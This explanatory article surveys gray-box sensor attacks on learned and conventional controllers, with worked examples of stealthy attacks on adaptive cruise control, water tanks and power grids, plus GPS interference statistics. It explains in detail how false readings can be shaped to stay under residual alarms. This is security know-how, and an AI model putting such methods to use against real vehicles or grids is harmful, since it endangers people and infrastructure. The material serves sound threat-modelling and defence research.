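# Gray-box sensor attacks on learned controllers: what the attacker knows, what it may change, and how the threat is tested

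## How false sensor readings mislead an intact controller

A feedback controller is a device or program that reads sensors on a physical system and issues commands to keep that system where its operators want it. Thermostats and cruise control work this way, as do the controllers of chemical reactors, drones and traffic lights. A learned controller gets its rule for turning readings into commands from training rather than from an engineer's formula. The rule is usually a neural network, and the training is usually reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, mostly in simulation, and adjusts its internal numbers to increase a reward that its designers chose. In a gray-box sensor attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the controller and can falsify some of its readings while it runs, but cannot read or change the numbers that training fixed.

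The danger of false sensor readings predates learned control. *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) reports tests of false readings on a standard simulation of a chemical reactor. The reactor normally runs at a pressure of 2,700 kilopascals and becomes unsafe above 3,000. The researchers replaced the pressure reading with the lowest value the sensor can report. The controller, which was working correctly, responded by turning down the valve that vents gas, and the true pressure climbed past 3,000 after about 20 hours. False readings from two other sensors, one for the production rate and one for the composition of the vented gas, never pushed the reactor out of its safe range, even at the extremes of what those sensors can report. The harm depends on which reading the attacker falsifies and how the controller uses it.

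### The loop and its notation

The physical system under control is the plant. Sensors measure it. The policy, which is the learned function at the centre of the controller, takes the readings and produces a command, and actuators such as motors, valves and brakes carry the command out. The plant changes, the sensors measure it again, and the cycle repeats, many times a second in a car and every few minutes in some factories. With an attacker in the loop, one turn of the cycle at time t looks like this:

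    o_t = h(s_t)
    a_t = π(o_t + δ_t)
    s_{t+1} drawn from P(· | s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the true state of the plant, meaning all the physical facts that affect what happens next, such as positions, speeds and pressures. The function h represents the sensors, and o_t is the list of unaltered readings they produce. The attacker adds δ_t, a list of the same length with a zero for each reading left unchanged. The policy π receives the sum and returns the command a_t. P gives the probabilities of the possible next states, accounting for the laws of motion and for chance effects from wind, friction or other people.

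The symbol δ_t appears only in the second line. The third line contains the true state and the command, so the plant moves from its actual state, and false readings do harm only through the commands that follow them. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines its problem this way and gives the example of a car that plans its route from a shifted GPS position and hits a wall. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) likewise states that a false observation at one step affects the future only if it changes the decision at that step. This is strictly true for a policy that uses only the latest reading, but a controller with memory can store a false reading and act on it later.

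Zhang and colleagues also proved that the loss in expected reward is at most a constant times the largest change that any allowed false reading can cause in the policy's command probabilities. A policy whose probabilities never change therefore loses nothing. With a common setting, in which each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest one-step reward, but the loss can never exceed 200 times that reward. The theorem is informative only where false readings shift the command probabilities by about 1% or less. For policies that shift more, the outcome can be as bad as possible. In a three-state toy problem from the same paper, an attacker who misreports the states reduces the policy that is best without an attack to zero reward, while a policy that picks commands at random still earns some reward.

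The policy π carries no time subscript because it does not change during the attack. Engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults, and *Adversarial Policies* (2019) gives this as the reason for treating the victim, the deployed policy under attack, as fixed. That sets measurement attacks apart from three neighbours:

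- Poisoning corrupts the data or rewards during training, so the harm is already in the policy when it goes into service.
- Altering the parameters means rewriting the controller itself, much as the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reprogrammed industrial controllers.
- Falsifying commands changes a_t on its way to the actuators and bypasses the policy altogether.

An attacker who overwrites commands can demand full throttle, whereas false sensor readings affect the car only through the controller's own rule. *Detecting subtle cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles* (2023) infers that a car with falsified sensors will probably accelerate and brake less extremely than one with falsified commands.

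### How large a false reading is

Zhang and colleagues remark that the problem would become trivial if the attacker could report anything, because the readings would carry no information. According to Schott and colleagues, training against such an attacker ends in a policy that gives every action the same probability. Every threat model, the statement of what an attacker wants, knows, sees and can change, therefore needs a limit, most commonly a cap on the size of δ_t, called the perturbation budget. Size can be measured in several ways. Suppose a car's controller receives three readings: the gap to the car ahead, in metres, and the rate at which that gap changes and the car's own speed, both in metres per second.

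| False change to the three readings | ℓ∞ (largest change) | ℓ2 (root of summed squares) | ℓ0 (readings changed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3, −0.4, 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| +0.4, +0.4, +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 3 |
| +2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each of these measures is a norm that suits a different model of the attacker. An ℓ∞ cap lets the attacker change every sensor reading, but none of them by much. An ℓ2 cap limits the combined size of the changes, so a large change to one reading leaves less room to change the others. An ℓ0 cap describes an attacker who has taken over one or a few sensors and can make them report any value. *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) limits its attacker to a stated number of the system's sensors in this way. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms compare or add readings in different units, such as metres and metres per second, so a single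 cap makes sense only once the readings are on a common scale.

In research on learned policies, the attacker's budget usually applies to each time step separately. For example, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, let the attacker replace the true reading at each step with any point within a fixed distance of it. Such a rule does not require the false readings to make sense as a sequence.

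### Residuals and alarms

The defender can also limit the attack by checking readings against predictions. Many control systems contain a model of the plant that predicts the next reading from earlier readings and commands. The residual is the difference between the received reading and the predicted one. Even without an attack, residuals are never quite zero because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect. The designer therefore has to choose an alarm threshold, the residual level above which the system reports a fault or an attack.

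Lowering the alarm threshold can catch attacks sooner but causes more false alarms. Cárdenas and colleagues ran their simulated reactor 1,000 times, for 40 simulated hours each, without any attack. High thresholds produced no false alarms, and they accepted that an attack might go unnoticed for a couple of hours because the reactor needs at least ten to become unsafe. With thresholds a tenth as high, the three monitored sensors raised 220 false alarms in total. An attacker who knows roughly where the threshold lies can try to stay under it, in which case the threshold, rather than a norm bound, limits how far the readings can stray.

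### A car that follows another

Adaptive cruise control shows both limits at work. Wang, Shang and Stern (2024), in *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Vehicles*, use a standard model in which the car's acceleration depends on how far the gap is from its target and on how fast the gap is changing. With round numbers, and with the target fixed at 20 metres (in the full model it grows with speed), the rule is:

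    acceleration = 0.5 × (reported gap − 20 m) + 1.0 × (rate of change of gap)

The first term pulls the gap towards 20 metres and the second damps the motion. Suppose the car ahead holds a steady speed and the follower starts at the right distance, so that both terms are zero. The attacker then adds a constant 2 metres to the reported gap. The controller receives 22 and commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. The follower speeds up and the true gap shrinks, which makes the second term negative and slows the approach. After two seconds the true gap is about 19 metres, and after ten it has settled at 18. The reported gap is then 20 and both terms are zero again, so the controller commands no further acceleration. Stronger or weaker gains would change how quickly the gap settles, but it would always settle at 20 metres minus the error.

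A residual alarm is most likely to catch this attack at the first false reading, which differs from its prediction by 2 metres. After that, the predictions are also based on false readings, so the residual drops to almost zero.

The attacker does better to start with no error and increase it by 0.1 metres each second. Suppose the rate of change comes from a separate, unaltered measurement.

| Seconds | Error added (m) | Reported gap (m) | True gap (m) |
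|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 20.2 | 19.2 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 15.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 20.2 | 10.2 |

The true gap has shrunk by about half, while the reported gap has moved by 20 centimetres. The commands also look ordinary. The follower is closing at 0.1 metres per second, so the second term contributes −0.1, the first contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.1, and the commanded acceleration is zero. (If the controller calculates the rate of change from the false gap instead, the reported gap stays at 20.0 metres and the true gap reaches 10.0.) With one reading a second, each residual is 0.1 metres, so an alarm set at half a metre never triggers. A half-metre limit on the error itself would have stopped the drift after five seconds, with the true gap at 19.5 metres. The same limit therefore permits very different attacks depending on whether it applies to the residual or the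 error. The alarm misses the drift because it checks each residual separately. All hundred residuals here have the same sign, and an alarm that adds them up over time is more sensitive to small errors that persist. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) applies this kind of alarm to electricity networks.

Tadj (2026), in *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production*, measured the same effect in a simulated food plant whose energy meter reads too low. A simple check that compares each reading with its normal range caught a constant error in 92% of runs when Tadj inserted the false readings afterwards, so that the controller never reacted to them. When the controller did react, the check caught the error in 14% of runs. For a slow drift, the detection rate fell from 100% to 3%. The controller was pushing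 the false reading back to its target, which moved the true energy level away from that target. An alarm based on residuals did far better, catching the constant error in 89% of runs and the drift in 66%.

Smoothing the readings does not solve the problem either. A Kalman filter, the usual smoothing tool, moves its estimate only part of the way towards each new reading. If it moves a fifth of the way each time, its estimate takes in 20% of a constant error in a car's reported speed after one reading and 89% after ten. In *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026) simulated a car with such a filter and a small, sustained error in its own speed reading. The true gap to the car ahead first widened, then collapsed almost to zero. The paper does not explain why the gap stopped widening and collapsed, so it is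 stronger evidence that the filter fails than of how it fails.

None of these controllers is learned, and their fixed formulas make them easy to follow. In the car, 2 metres of error always changes the command by 1 metre per second squared. A neural network's output need not change in proportion to its inputs, so a small, well-chosen change to the inputs can produce a large change in the output. Much of the research on learned controllers concerns how an attacker finds that change without seeing inside the network.

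### Three questions for each case

To assess a gray-box sensor attack, a reader needs to know which partial knowledge the attacker has, what limits the attacker, and what evidence supports both answers. The limit may be a norm, an alarm, or the false readings that a person with that kind of access could really produce. Most of the evidence comes from simulation.

*Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (Umsonst and Sandberg, 2021) reports a laboratory test of a stealthy sensor attack, meaning one designed not to trigger the alarm. Against one type of controller, the damage came close to the theoretical worst case. Against a controller that also adds up its past errors, the attack was still possible in theory, but in the laboratory it progressed more slowly, and an attacker without perfect knowledge of the controller's internal state could not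 avoid detection.

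## What white-box, gray-box and black-box mean for a controller

Machine-learning researchers usually describe what an attacker knows with one of three labels. White-box means that the attacker knows everything about the victim, black-box means little or nothing, and gray-box covers everything in between. The labels suit an image classifier, which is a single program that takes a picture and returns a category. A controller, however, works inside a loop, and an attacker may know about the plant, the policy, the live readings or the alarm without knowing about the others. Papers also define the labels differently, so two attackers with the same label can know very different things.

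### Three axes from control theory

Control theorists have a more explicit scheme. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, place each attacker on three axes:

- Model knowledge is what the attacker knows beforehand about the plant, the controller's algorithm and the alarm.
- Disclosure is the set of sensor and command channels that the attacker can read while the system runs.
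- Disruption is the set of channels that the attacker can change, plus any direct physical access to the plant.

In symbols, the false data that the attacker adds at time t is

    δ_t = g(K, I_t)

where K is the prior knowledge, I_t is everything the attacker has read so far, and g is the rule that turns the two into an attack. Disruption determines which entries of δ_t can differ from zero. In this framework those entries can include falsified commands and physical interference as well as false readings. An eavesdropper has disclosure alone and cannot disturb the plant.

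A replay attack needs no model. The attacker records readings while the plant runs normally and later feeds them back to the controller, usually to hide some physical interference. The attacker must be able to read and change the same channels.

Bias injection needs no reading at all, but it does need some knowledge of the model. The attacker adds a constant error b and has to know two long-run gains: G_x, which gives the resulting shift in the plant's state, and G_r, which gives the shift in the residual. The worst undetected bias solves

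    make |G_x b| as large as possible while |G_r b| ≤ alarm margin

Suppose each unit of sensor bias eventually shifts a tank's water level by 2 units and the residual by 0.05, and the alarm tolerates a residual shift of up to 0.25. The largest undetected bias is then 5 units, which shifts the level by 10, and halving the alarm's margin would halve both. An attacker who can change several channels does the most damage with the combination of biases that moves the state most per unit of residual. If some combination moves the state without moving the residual, the damage has no upper limit in this model. As in the car example, the attacker has to introduce the error gradually to avoid the alarm.

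The zero-dynamics attack is an extreme case in which the attacker has a perfect model of the plant but no live data, and needs no knowledge of the controller or the alarm. It falsifies commands rather than sensor readings, so it is not a measurement attack. In some plants, a pattern of commands can move the state while its effects on the sensors cancel out. The pattern grows or shrinks by a fixed factor at each step. If the factor is greater than 1, the hidden movement grows until the plant leaves its safe range.

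### Four water tanks

Teixeira and colleagues staged these attacks on a laboratory plant in which two pumps feed four connected tanks. A remote computer, connected over a wireless network, ran a residual alarm and a conventional controller, not a learned one. An empty or overflowing tank counted as unsafe. They also tried blocking the readings.

| Attack | Known beforehand | Read | Changed | Outcome |
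|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Which sensor the theft of water would disturb | Sensor 2 | Sensor 2, and the water in tank 4 | Tank 4 ran empty; no alarm |
| Bias injection | Long-run gains of the loop and the alarm | Nothing | Sensor 1 and pump 1 | Tank 4 overflowed after about 155 seconds; no alarm |
| Zero dynamics | Exact plant model | Nothing | Both pumps | Tank 3 ran empty after about 25 seconds; alarm only afterwards |
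| Blocked readings | Nothing | Nothing | Both sensors, with 90% of readings lost | No significant change; no alarm |

The replay attacker did need some knowledge. The attacker controlled only one of the two sensors, so had to know where to take water without disturbing the other sensor's reading. An attacker who controls every sensor does not need to know this.

The attacker with the exact plant model was the only one to set off the alarm, so more knowledge did not make the attack harder to detect. The alarm went off because the attack's effects stopped cancelling once a tank had run dry and a pump had reached its limit. By then the plant was already in an unsafe state. The replay hid a theft, the bias also shifted a pump command, and the zero-dynamics attack did not touch the sensors, so none of the three harmful attacks worked through false readings alone. The experiment supports sorting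 attackers by the three axes, but it does not measure how much harm false readings could do by themselves.

### The machine-learning labels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) provides the closest thing to official definitions in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). A black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system, but may be able to query the model, that is, run it on chosen inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box covers the range between the two. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, one who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data, and one who has data from the same distribution as the training data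 and knows how the system represents its inputs.

An attacker who has a controller's parameters but not its training data may be classed as white-box or gray-box, depending on the definition. The parameters are enough to compute gradients, which show how to nudge each reading so that the command changes most. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) describes an attacker who uses the readings and the weights of the victim's network, but needs neither the reward function nor a model of the plant. The paper calls this attacker white-box. Under NIST's definition, the same attacker could be gray-box if the training data stayed secret.

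Surveys of reinforcement learning security categorize attackers differently. Schott and colleagues use two categories. Their white-box attacker knows the policy, the value function (the system's estimate of future reward) and possibly a model of the environment. Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, use three. Their example of a gray-box attacker sees states and rewards but lacks details of the learning algorithm, while their black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. A controller's inputs are readings of the state, so these two attackers may differ only in access to the rewards.

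The definitions conflict more sharply over the training environment. *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts partial information about that environment as gray-box knowledge, but *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets a black-box attacker interact with the victim's environment before the attack and train a substitute policy there. In the black-box example in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker can only watch the agent act.

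### What the gray-box attacker is missing

The terms have further meanings in work on control systems. In *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues (2021) call an attacker gray-box if it can read the controller's latest estimate of the plant's state during the attack, and black-box if it sees only the sensor readings. Both attackers use the estimator's internal values to prepare offline. The paper's abstract still calls the whole approach gray-box, and so does the summary of that work in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

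In tests of defences that transform a policy's inputs, gray-box can mean that the attacker has the policy's parameters but does not know the defence. An engineer who keeps the parameters secret learns little from such a test about how well that secrecy protects the controller.

*Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) uses "gray-box" to describe partial knowledge of the neural networks that detect attacks on industrial plants. An appendix lists what the attacker knows and has. The attacker knows which families of neural network the detectors belong to and how they typically prepare their data, but not their weights, training data or thresholds. The attacker also has recordings of normal operation from a related process and, in some cases, a noisy yes-or-no alarm signal at most once a second. The attacker does not know the controller's program or gains.

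The same appendix limits what this attacker can do. The attacker can delay a few signals for a bounded time but cannot alter any value. The main text is looser and describes an attacker capable of "interfering with" the controller's inputs and outputs. Even a pure delay can produce a false reading in the sense used for measurement attacks. If the controller receives the reading from d steps ago in place of the current one, the error is

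    δ_t = o_{t−d} − o_t

which is zero only if the reading has not changed in the meantime. A delay therefore does little to a slowly changing tank level and more to a fast-moving one.

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, also study attackers who hide from a neural-network alarm. Their white-box attacker knows the detector's model, its current internal values and its exact thresholds. Their black-box attacker knows the general detection scheme, including that it uses deep learning, but not the architecture, internal values or thresholds. This is close to what Pasikhani and colleagues call gray-box. NIST's definition allows a black-box attacker to make queries, but Erba and colleagues rule them out because a trial input to a live system might set off the alarm. A person probing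 an online image classifier can make thousands of failed attempts without that risk.

### Ten items in place of one label

Listing what each attack requires removes most of the confusion over white-box, gray-box and black-box. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven kinds of attack by whether each needs the victim's gradients, value estimates or queries, a safety specification, recordings, or time in a training environment. A similar list for controllers in general should also include the plant, the detector and the live signals.

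The comparison below covers the five attacks just named that target a controller or its surrounding loop, plus a black-box attack described in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In that attack, the attacker trains an imitation of the victim, computes false readings against the imitation and then applies them to the victim.

"Executed actions" are commands that the attacker sees during the attack, and "recorded behaviour" means logs collected beforehand. "Part" means partial knowledge. A dash means the attack as defined does not involve the item, and a question mark means the definition leaves it open.

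| Attack | Paper's label | Parameters | Gradients | Value estimates | Queries | Executed actions | Live readings | Plant model | Detector | Training environment | Recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Whatever Does Not Kill* | White | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Khazraei and colleagues | Gray | – | – | – | on a copy | – | yes, plus state estimate | part | part | yes | yes |
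| Pasikhani and colleagues | Gray | no | no | – | no | yes | yes | no | part | yes | yes |
| *Characterizing Attacks* | Black | no | no | yes | ? | – | yes | – | – | – | yes |
| *Advantage-based Temporal Attack* | Black | no | no | no | – | – | yes | – | – | yes | – |
| Fan and colleagues | Black | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no | – | yes | yes |

All six attackers in the table have the live readings, so even a black-box attacker in this literature can usually observe the plant. An attacker who can insert a false value but cannot see the true one faces a harder problem than any of the six, and these studies do not show that such an attack would succeed.

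The black-box label is most clearly wrong for *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, whose attacker collects the victim's Q-values, the network's estimates of how much future reward each available action will bring. Suppose the Q-values for braking and coasting are 5.1 and 5.0 in one situation, and 9 and 1 in another. Someone who sees only the commands learns that the car brakes both times, while someone who sees the Q-values also learns that the first decision was nearly a tie, which a slight change to the readings might reverse. Q-values also make it easier to train an imitation of the policy, because each example includes a number for every action instead of only the chosen action.

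A deployed controller normally sends only the chosen command to its actuators, so an attacker who wants Q-values would usually need access to the controller's software or a copy of it. Schott and colleagues include the value function in what a white-box attacker knows, so by their account an attacker with Q-values has some white-box knowledge.

The question mark in that row marks another ambiguity, which is whether the attacker queried the victim or only recorded it. The attacker pairs short sequences of observations with the victim's Q-values. Collecting those pairs was querying if the attacker chose the observations, but recording if they arose while the victim worked. Fan and colleagues avoid the problem by counting any evaluation of the victim's policy outside its normal operation as a query. By that rule, their own attacker makes no queries, because it works from recordings of safe behaviour.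 However, the attacker trains in an environment matched to the victim's task, which could count as gray-box knowledge under the definition in *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning*.

The careful specification in the appendix to *Baiting AI* lists recordings and detector families but no training environment, although the attack program learned its timing in a simulated copy of the process. Building a faithful simulation takes knowledge of the plant, and that knowledge may well be harder to obtain than the name of a detector family.

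When the attacker has each item also matters. Khazraei and colleagues give both attackers the estimator's values during preparation, but only the gray-box attacker has the state estimate during the attack. Encrypting the estimate on the running system would therefore stop the gray-box attack but not the black-box one. Only protecting the offline copy and its logs would hinder both.

### Knowing a system and being able to change it

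None of the ten columns records what the attacker can change. The white-box attacker in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* knows all the weights in the victim's network but cannot directly influence them, and can alter only the observations. NIST likewise lists what attackers control separately from what they know, and adds that access to training data, source code or parameters may be crucial even for an attacker who cannot modify them.

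The car that follows another at 20 metres shows how the two quantities interact. Its controller multiplies the gap error by 0.5 and the gap's rate of change by 1.0. With constant errors added to the two readings, and the car ahead holding its speed, the true gap settles at

    20 − (error in gap) − 2 × (error in rate of change)

Suppose the attacker can add at most 1 metre to the gap reading and 1 metre per second to the rate reading. Changing only the gap reading brings the cars 1 metre closer, changing only the rate reading brings them 2 metres closer, and changing both brings them 3 metres closer. Knowing the controller's gains does not help an attacker who can reach only the gap sensor, but it helps one who can reach either sensor, but not both, choose between them. In this example, the sensors the attacker can change determine how much the gap can shrink, and knowledge helps the attacker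 achieve that maximum. Knowledge is usually more valuable against a learned policy, because the most damaging combination of errors can change from one state to the next.

Erba and colleagues make this separation in their threat model, which lists the sensors an attacker can read in one column and those it can change in another. One of their attackers reads every sensor but alters only some, while another can read and alter only a limited group. Either can be white-box or black-box, depending on what it knows about the detector. Their black-box attacker can rewrite sensor values. The gray-box attacker in *Baiting AI* knows somewhat more about the detector but can only delay signals, so ranking the two by label would put the attacker with weaker powers higher.

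The two quantities also need different protection. Keeping a policy's parameters secret limits what an attacker knows but does not stop anyone from sending a false reading. Authentication lets the receiver check that a reading is genuine, so it limits what an attacker can change even if the policy is public. Erba and colleagues expect that fully authenticated sensor signals would eventually prevent their attack at the physical-process level, though with drawbacks for normal operation.

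The distinction affects formal risk ratings for road vehicles. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, includes a method that scores the knowledge an attacker needs as a separate factor, "Knowledge of the Item". According to *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026), an attack that depends on detailed information about the system can receive a lower feasibility rating because that information is hard to obtain. Calling an attacker black-box when the attack depends on the victim's value estimates would therefore overstate the attack's feasibility.

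## Why sensors are thought easier to reach than the controller

Researchers who study sensor attacks usually assume that an attacker can reach a controller's sensors but not its learned parameters. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, a paper on training policies that provably tolerate some false readings. They write that tampering with sensor data is generally easier than changing a policy's commands or parameters while it runs. They offer no evidence for this, and even if it is true, an attacker may be able to read the parameters without changing them. The paper itself allows for attackers who know all the parameters.

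An attacker can corrupt what a controller receives by disturbing the sensor, altering its message on the way to the controller, or sending false reports as a source the controller already accepts. The case that sensors are exposed is easier to judge for each route separately.

### Disturbing the sensor

A sensor turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal, and outside interference can distort that signal before the electronics turn it into a number. An attacker can therefore falsify a reading without breaking into any computer. Encrypting or authenticating the reading does not prevent this, because the value is already false when the software first handles it.

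Tu, Rampazzi and Hei (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Control Loops in Sensor Attacks*, studied this route with inertial sensors, which measure how a device turns and accelerates and which sound can disturb. They define the three knowledge labels by what the attacker can see inside the device:

- A white-box attacker sees everything, including the sensor's output, the internal clock, the control algorithm and its parameters.
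- A gray-box attacker knows some of the parameters or models, or can read values off an external display without connecting to the device.
- A black-box attacker knows the general working principles and can watch the device from outside.

These definitions give a prominent place to something that research on learned policies mostly takes for granted. In the formula o_t + δ_t, the attacker normally picks δ_t and knows its value exactly. Someone who disturbs a sensor from outside knows what interference they sent but not what false reading it produced. The false part of an inertial reading swings back and forth, roughly as

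    δ_t = A × sin(θ_t)

where A is the size of the swing and θ_t is its phase, meaning the point in the cycle that it has reached. The attacker does not know the starting phase. The device also takes its samples at slightly irregular intervals, and these timing errors add up, so even an attacker who knew the phase at first would gradually lose track of it. If A is 2 degrees per second, the error at a given moment could be anything from −2 to +2, and the attacker cannot tell which way it is pushing.

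Tu and colleagues tested sensor interference on a self-balancing scooter. Steady interference made the wheel rock back and forth. When a program observed the motor from outside and adjusted the interference in response, the wheel kept turning in one direction and reached a high speed. The attacker could therefore use the motor's movement in place of the sensor's reading. Tu and colleagues describe this control as relative, because the attacker can push the motion one way or the other but cannot set the reading to a chosen value. They ran the scooter test from a few centimetres away and a second test, on a purpose-built device, from 60 centimetres.

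Neither device had a learned controller. The result supports the claim that outsiders can falsify a reading without touching the controller, but it is weak evidence that they could set a precise δ_t for every sensor at every step, as some attacks require. An attacker with this little precision would have trouble producing the combination of small errors that changes a neural network's output most.

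### Altering readings on the way

In a large system such as a power grid, measuring devices spread over a whole region send their readings to a control centre. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, base their threat model on this difference between dispersed sensors and a central controller. Grid operators often keep a secure copy of the control algorithm, and manufacturers treat the inner workings of many devices as trade secrets. An attacker would therefore find it hard to tamper with a learned controller directly and would falsify its inputs instead.

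In their simulations, the attacker estimates how sensitive the controller is to each reading by trying it slightly higher and slightly lower:

    slope for reading i ≈ [L(s + h·e_i) − L(s − h·e_i)] / 2h

Here s is the list of readings, h is a small step, e_i marks the reading under test, and L measures progress towards the attacker's goal, such as how far the commands have moved from normal. The attacker shifts every reading slightly in the harmful direction and repeats, staying within a limit of 5% on a normalised scale. Rough estimates of the slopes are enough because only their signs matter.

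One task was to keep voltages and power flows within limits. Chen and colleagues trained controllers with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and A2C, and compared them with a conventional controller that plans with a simplified model of the grid. They used a toy grid with 6 buses (connection points) and a standard test grid with 39. Rewards are averages over 200 test samples, and more negative is worse.

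| Grid and controller | True readings | Random errors | Chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 buses, conventional | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 6 buses, PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6 buses, A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 39 buses, conventional | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| 39 buses, PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39 buses, A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

Chosen errors reduced the conventional controller's average performance by about 0.1 on the small grid and 1.0 on the large one. The learned controllers' average performance fell far more on both grids, by between 2.8 and 12.5. Results varied widely (the standard deviation for PPO on the large grid was 12.5), and PPO oddly did better on the large grid with random errors than with none. In another test on the small grid, false readings led the PPO controller to charge a battery at peak demand, and one power line was overloaded for more than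 8 hours out of 24.

The second task was to keep a grid running by switching lines and rearranging connections. Deliberately chosen errors cut the average reward from 202 to 42, while random errors of the same size cut it only to 169. The controller's estimates for its best few actions were nearly equal, so its choice was easy to change.

These results show what false readings could do to a learned grid controller, but they are weaker evidence that an attacker could find the right ones. Each round of the slope calculation takes two trial runs of the controller per reading, or 200 for a grid with 100 readings. On a live grid, every trial would be a false reading that the controller acts on, so the attacker would need a private copy of the controller. That is hard to reconcile with the argument that operators keep the algorithm secure. Chen and colleagues also assume, without testing, that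 a 5% change would get past the grid's checks for bad data.

*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Undetectable Attacks against Automatic Generation Control*, by Shereen, Kazari and Dán, better supports the claim that messages are exposed. It studies a conventional controller that adjusts power stations to keep the grid's frequency steady. According to the paper, common protocols for grid messages do not require authentication or encryption, and the security recommendations for those protocols are optional. Even when operators authenticate messages, an attacker who steals a measuring device's credentials or exploits a flaw in the device can make it send false readings that pass the check.

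Some readings are harder to falsify than others, even on the same network. Frequency is nearly the same across a grid area, so an operator can check one frequency reading against others in the same area. Readings of power flow on particular lines are more numerous, and Shereen and colleagues expect them to be harder to secure.

However, their attacker does know other parts of the system: the model of the grid, which alarms the operator uses, and how one of those alarms works internally. They argue that insiders could leak such information or an eavesdropper could estimate it over a long period. In simulation, an attack program trained by reinforcement learning moved the grid's frequency by as much as 0.6 hertz from its normal 60. With thresholds that gave a false alarm in one unattacked run in a thousand, a residual alarm caught about 28% of the attacks designed to avoid it. A simpler alarm,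 based on the error the controller tries to reduce, caught between 1% and 8% of the attacks designed to avoid that one.

If the operator reacted at once to any alarm, attacks designed around the wrong alarm did negligible harm before they were detected. Access to the messages let an attacker send false readings, but the attacker could not keep sending them unless the attack was designed around the right alarm.

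### Reports from outsiders

Some controllers depend on data from people who do not work for the operator. A traffic signal may use positions that passing cars report, and a mobile network may use signal measurements that phones send. A dishonest sender can submit false data without breaking into anything, because the system already accepts its reports. Authentication does little to prevent this, because it confirms who sent a report but not whether the report is true.

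Shipping shows how far such reports can differ from the facts. Ships broadcast their identity and position over the Automatic Identification System, and authorities use the broadcasts to count traffic. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British office that passes security information to merchant ships, includes a traffic map of the Strait of Hormuz, with a note that the map omits ships that are not broadcasting. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) reported that in late September 2026 tracking data showed fewer than ten ships a day passing through the strait, while US naval data showed about 30. Ships that were not broadcasting probably explain much of the gap. The count could be wrong without anyone attacking a computer, although here the reports were missing rather than false.

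### What has happened outside the laboratory

Stuxnet, the best-known case of falsified readings in industry, is poor evidence that sensors are easier to reach than controllers. The worm recorded readings during normal operation at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and replayed them to the operators while it sabotaged the centrifuges. It was already running on the industrial controllers when it replayed the readings, and it did the damage through the commands. Teixeira and colleagues later staged this kind of replay attack with water tanks.

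Interference with satellite navigation is far more common and comes closer to the sensor attacks in this literature, because the attacker transmits from outside the vessel or aircraft without entering its computers. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals so that the receiver loses its position, while spoofing imitates them so that it calculates a false one. Only spoofing is a measurement attack that adds δ_t to a reading. A controller can usually detect a missing reading and fall back on something else, but a plausible false position gives it no such warning.

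The incident database of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, received 36,253 reports of GPS interference between January 2023 and September 2024, including 25,756 of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing, according to IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025). The database also held 8,896 reports involving the system that warns pilots of nearby terrain. This automatic safety system relies on the aircraft's position, so a false position can mislead it. Reports of jamming were 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reports of spoofing were 193% higher, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*.

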